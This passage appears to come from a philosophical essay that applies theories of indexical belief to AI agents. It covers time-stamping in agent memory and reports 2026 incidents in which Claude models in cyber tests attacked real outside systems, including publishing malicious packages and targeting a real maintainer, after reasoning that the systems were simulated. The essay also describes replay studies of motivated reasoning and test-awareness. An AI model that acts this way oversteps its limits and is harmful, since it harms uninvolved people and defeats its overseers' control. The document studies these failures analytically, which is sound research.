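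Claim (c), that most intentions have no part that represents the thinker, could therefore be true even if action always requires a representation of the present. Millikan could accept that requirement. Morgan requires a thought about the present, and on Millikan's account the professor has one, because the time of the thought represents the time of the meeting. They would disagree only if Morgan also required the thought to be indexical in Millikan's sense, and his argument doesn't establish that it must be.

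Tool calls differ from intentions in the way that matters to Morgan, because the time of a call settles when the action happens. The harness normally runs a call at once or not at all. The line "Switch to the new database at 03:00" is more like his intention to exercise, because it may sit in the file for hours. Engineers could use a scheduler, a program that starts a session at 03:00 with the input "Switch to the new database". The model would then act at the right time without representing the time, although the scheduler would still have to check a clock.

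Morgan could reply that the model in this case doesn't choose when to act, so its timing isn't intentional. But he allows that Ofra's choice of means can happen below the level of her intentions, and a scheduler, rather than the part of an agent that reasons, can likewise set the agent's timing.

Two sessions may read the same line and both switch the database, as can happen with a shared task list. Morgan says that when one person delegates to another, the second forms their own intention, so each still acts on their own intention. The same would be true of the two sessions, but they could still do the job twice.

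### Putting dates into notes

A note's writer can avoid the problem with "now" by writing the date instead, but memory systems follow conflicting rules. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, requires the writer to add dates wherever the conversation makes them clear, as in "yesterday (2026-06-08)". *TiMem* (2026) instead requires session summaries to keep phrases such as "last night" unchanged. The system in *EnSIMem* (2026) stores both the phrase and the date of the conversation it came from, so a reader can later work out which year "last year" was.

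Dates help only if they belong to the right event. In one example from *Memory Tax* (2026), a user had said "I just fixed that broken fence", and a system that retrieved only the user's words wrongly concluded that the user had trimmed the goats' hooves first. A system that had stored a date for both jobs got the order right. In another example, the user had seen goldfinches a week before the conversation, but this second system recorded the sighting under the date of the conversation. It therefore answered that the user had owned a pair of binoculars for three weeks before the sighting, when the right answer was two.

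A date shows how old a note is, but not how long its content is likely to remain true. The verb can indicate that. "The migration is running" suggests something temporary, while "The migration runs on the new server" suggests a standing arrangement. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested whether models preserve this difference when they write notes. They gave three models 381 usable pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 pairs, the model changed "am working" to "works" and left the other statement as it was, and the reverse never happened.

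The change affected what some later models did. Given an eight-month-old note and a request that depended on it, GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user for 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Kimi K2.6 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, and several other models showed none. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words with the date. For the migration, the best note would be something like "At 16:40 on 3 December, the migration was still running."

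### Knowing the date and using it

The session that reads this note also needs to know today's date. A harness can supply it in the input, but a model may state the date correctly and still fail to apply it everywhere it matters. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by asking models for the current year directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2019 there", to see whether they chose "was" or a present or future form. When the prompt gave a new year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7%. The study used fairly small open models and whole years, so the result may not carry over to an agent's decisions from one day to the next.

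A session can avoid dates by running a command that shows whether the migration is still in progress. The result describes the migration at the moment the command runs, without needing the word "now". But the harness keeps the result in the transcript, where it can become outdated just as the note did.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models allow for elapsed time. In each conversation, an agent has already used a tool to look something up or change something, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. Each conversation had three versions, which differed only in how much time had passed before that question. People judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When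 every message began with the time, which a harness could add, no model scored above 65%.

When given timestamps, most models used the tool more often, even where people thought it unnecessary. They also used it more in longer conversations, so they may have judged a result's age partly by how many messages had followed it. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their written reasoning passages. These models are now old, and Cheng and colleagues found that training small open models on examples greatly improved their choices. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 cases where later events made a memory out of date. Models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still fail to use the new information.

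A model "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026), but newer agents keep track of time well when their transcripts contain evidence of it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. Claude Code and Codex both let an agent check a clock with a tool call, and every transcript the researchers examined contained other clues, such as times in logs. With this evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the clues and the models' hidden reasoning, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

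The harness could supply the missing information without putting it into words. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a way to give a model the elapsed time as a hidden number, outside the prompt text, that can influence which action the model selects.

An agent with a clock can still lack a record of when something began. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Fable 5.1 to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. In Codex, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after fifteen minutes. The instruction didn't specify a starting time, because the 75 seconds were supposed to start when the agent received it. The agent instead counted from its own "now" when it checked the clock, and the morning session might make the same mistake with the note about the migration.

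## Agents told they were in a simulation while acting on real systems

In four sets of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models were wrong about where their commands were going. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, and the models entered systems that belonged to outsiders.

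### What the prompts said and what the models saw

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The models made different mistakes:

| Model | What it took the outside systems for | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | parts of a simulated internet | the session timed out |
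| An internal research model | other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company that was taking part in the exercise | the company's system stopped responding |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | machines set up for the exercise | it used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public package repository and got into a security company's database, despite plenty of evidence that both were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of cases. At one point it wrote that publishing to the real repository would not be okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

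The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company it was attacking was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It had assumed this because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise.

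The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised this and tried to give up. The command to end the test didn't work because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine.

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September, it judged instead that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also said that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It was most concerned about the case of Mythos 5.

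### Executing a command and choosing it

None of these models needed a true belief about where it was in order to act there. The harness and the network determined where each command went, so a package that the model called simulated still arrived in the real repository. Similarly, an actor can fire a loaded gun while believing it is a harmless prop.

Mythos 5 did need some true beliefs, for instance about which sites would respond. But it didn't need to know whether the sites were real, and its own reasoning sometimes reflected this. Anthropic found five places where the model met signs of the real internet and concluded that its next step would work either way. (It wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them.)

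Publishing that package would have been acceptable on a sealed network, but on the internet it was an attack on strangers. Whatever chooses the command has to allow for this difference, though the harness doesn't, because it sends the command in the same way on both networks. The watching bees likewise don't have to allow for a second hive. So the tool call can leave out an element that the reasoning behind it must represent.

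The early Opus 4.6 had the opposite trouble. It chose correctly when it tried to stop, but nothing carried out its choice.

### The institute's replays

In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately switched on the internet connection, which was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model noted that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently took the developers for part of the exercise.

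To find out what information would have stopped the model, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before it submitted its code:

1. They took the summary that stood in for the model's earlier work and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some of these described the network as the live public internet, the maintainer as outside the authorised targets, and the consequences as falling on real people.
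3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

It took about four clarifications before the model answered, more often than not, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

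Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The summary also listed next steps, which still included the attack. Millikan distinguishes descriptive representations from directive ones. The 16 clarifications changed what the summary described, but its plan still directed the model to carry on. The order not to attack was a directive, and it had much more effect than all the descriptions together. Some of the result may therefore come from a conflict in the model's notes between the facts and the plan. A replay that kept the clarifications but deleted the attack from the next steps would show how much of the result this conflict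 explains.

### Disconnected, disbelieved or outweighed

One explanation is that the model represented the maintainer as a real outsider, but this representation did not affect which commands it chose. This would fit Millikan's emphasis on use, since a model can use information to answer a question without using it to choose a command. Similarly, an amnesiac Millikan could use the thought "Ruth Millikan is in danger" to answer questions about Ruth Millikan without the thought making her run.

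The alternative is that the information did bear on the choice, but the model either didn't believe it or gave it little weight. A simple model of the decision makes the difference clearer. Suppose an agent goes ahead with an attack whenever

- *B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the value it puts on finishing the task, *p* is the probability it gives to the target being a real outsider, and *H* is how bad it takes the harm to such a person to be. If the model disbelieved the clarifications, *p* was low when it chose. If it gave them little weight, *p* was high but *H* was small compared with *B*. If the information was disconnected, *p* may have been high, as the model's answers suggest, but the choice didn't depend on *p* at all.

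Anthropic's replays of the package incident are evidence against complete disconnection. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, moderate signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions still seemed disconnected from those signs, since it went ahead about as often as before. But a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from using that route in every replay. In 22% of these replays, it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package, which it would have had no reason to do if the difference between real and simulated systems played no part in its choices.

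The research model provides similar evidence. When researchers replayed it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

The timing of the model's answers supports disbelief as an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it learned justified this. Another model, which judged only the tool calls and their results, found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and in favour of one in a single replay. So part of the mismatch between the model's answers and its actions may come from comparing an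 answer given at the start with an action taken many turns later.

The reasons it gave were also poor. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so they call this "motivated reasoning".

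Disbelief can't explain everything, however, because the model resumed the attack at a point where it would usually have called the attack harmful. Either its choice didn't take the information into account, or the task outweighed it. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The model may have stopped taking the reminder into account, or may have given it less weight against the task.

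The most direct experiment for separating these explanations would ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person, leave its answer in the transcript and let it continue. If the model had the information but had not connected it to its choice, seeing its own answer should often make it stop. If it disbelieved the information, it should take the answer back. If it gave the harm little weight, it should stand by the answer and attack anyway. In a similar test, Anthropic researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of cases it retreated to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back. This favours disbelief only weakly, because the chance it had admitted was usually small.

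Researchers could also keep the maintainer real and vary the harm, from a wasted hour to the loss of someone's savings. An agent that gives harm some weight should attack less as the harm grows. If its belief that the maintainer is real doesn't affect its actions, the amount of harm should make no difference. A third experiment would test whether the model uses the same belief for something harmless, such as deciding how long to wait for a reply. It might wait until morning if it took the maintainer for a person who sleeps rather than a script. If it waited and still attacked, the belief would be guiding its actions, and the problem would be that it gave the person's interests so little weight.

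Measuring the model's internal activity just before each command would avoid relying on its answers. Anthropic used a tool that turns internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's text described it as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's text is sometimes made up.

For Mythos 5, the present evidence favours some disbelief, which the task itself seems to have encouraged, over pure disconnection. In Millikan's theory, the fault would then lie in a producer that no longer matches its signs to the world, rather than in a sound belief that fails to reach its consumer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish the task. "The maintainer is simulated" would then work partly as a permission, although it has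 the form of a description. Anthropic found no sign that milder forms of biased reasoning increased during the relevant training. Its alternative explanation is that many training environments really are simulations, so a model may lean towards this conclusion whenever it is uncertain. Such a habit would have been accurate in training but would fail outside it, as a bee's flight fails when somebody has moved the flowers.

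### Is this a belief about oneself?

A defender of the essential indexical could object that none of this concerns self-representation. The actor's mistake was about a gun. The belief that the maintainer is a real person is about the maintainer, and anybody could hold it. The objection is right about the institute's replays, which test whether facts about someone else affect what an agent does.

The belief about the network is different. Two copies of an agent could have identical transcripts while one is on a sealed network and the other is on the internet. Each could know that there are two copies and which network each is on, and still not know which copy it is. Lewis's two gods are in the same position. Each copy lacks a locating belief in Perry's sense, and it needs that belief to decide whether to publish the package.

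Whether an agent is being tested is also a fact about its own situation, and newer models' beliefs about this seem to affect what they do. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without this suspicion.

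A locating belief doesn't have to contain "I". The line that stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route described a host and mentioned no agent. It was enough because it was the output of the model's own command, so it could only be about the network the model was using. For one of the two copies, "Commands from this session reach the public internet" would also be enough.

Permission looks like a harder case, because one agent may have it while another doesn't, and Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it did. In Anthropic's replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business hardly changed this. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. The notice didn't have to name Opus 4.7, because it applied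 to anyone who reached the system.
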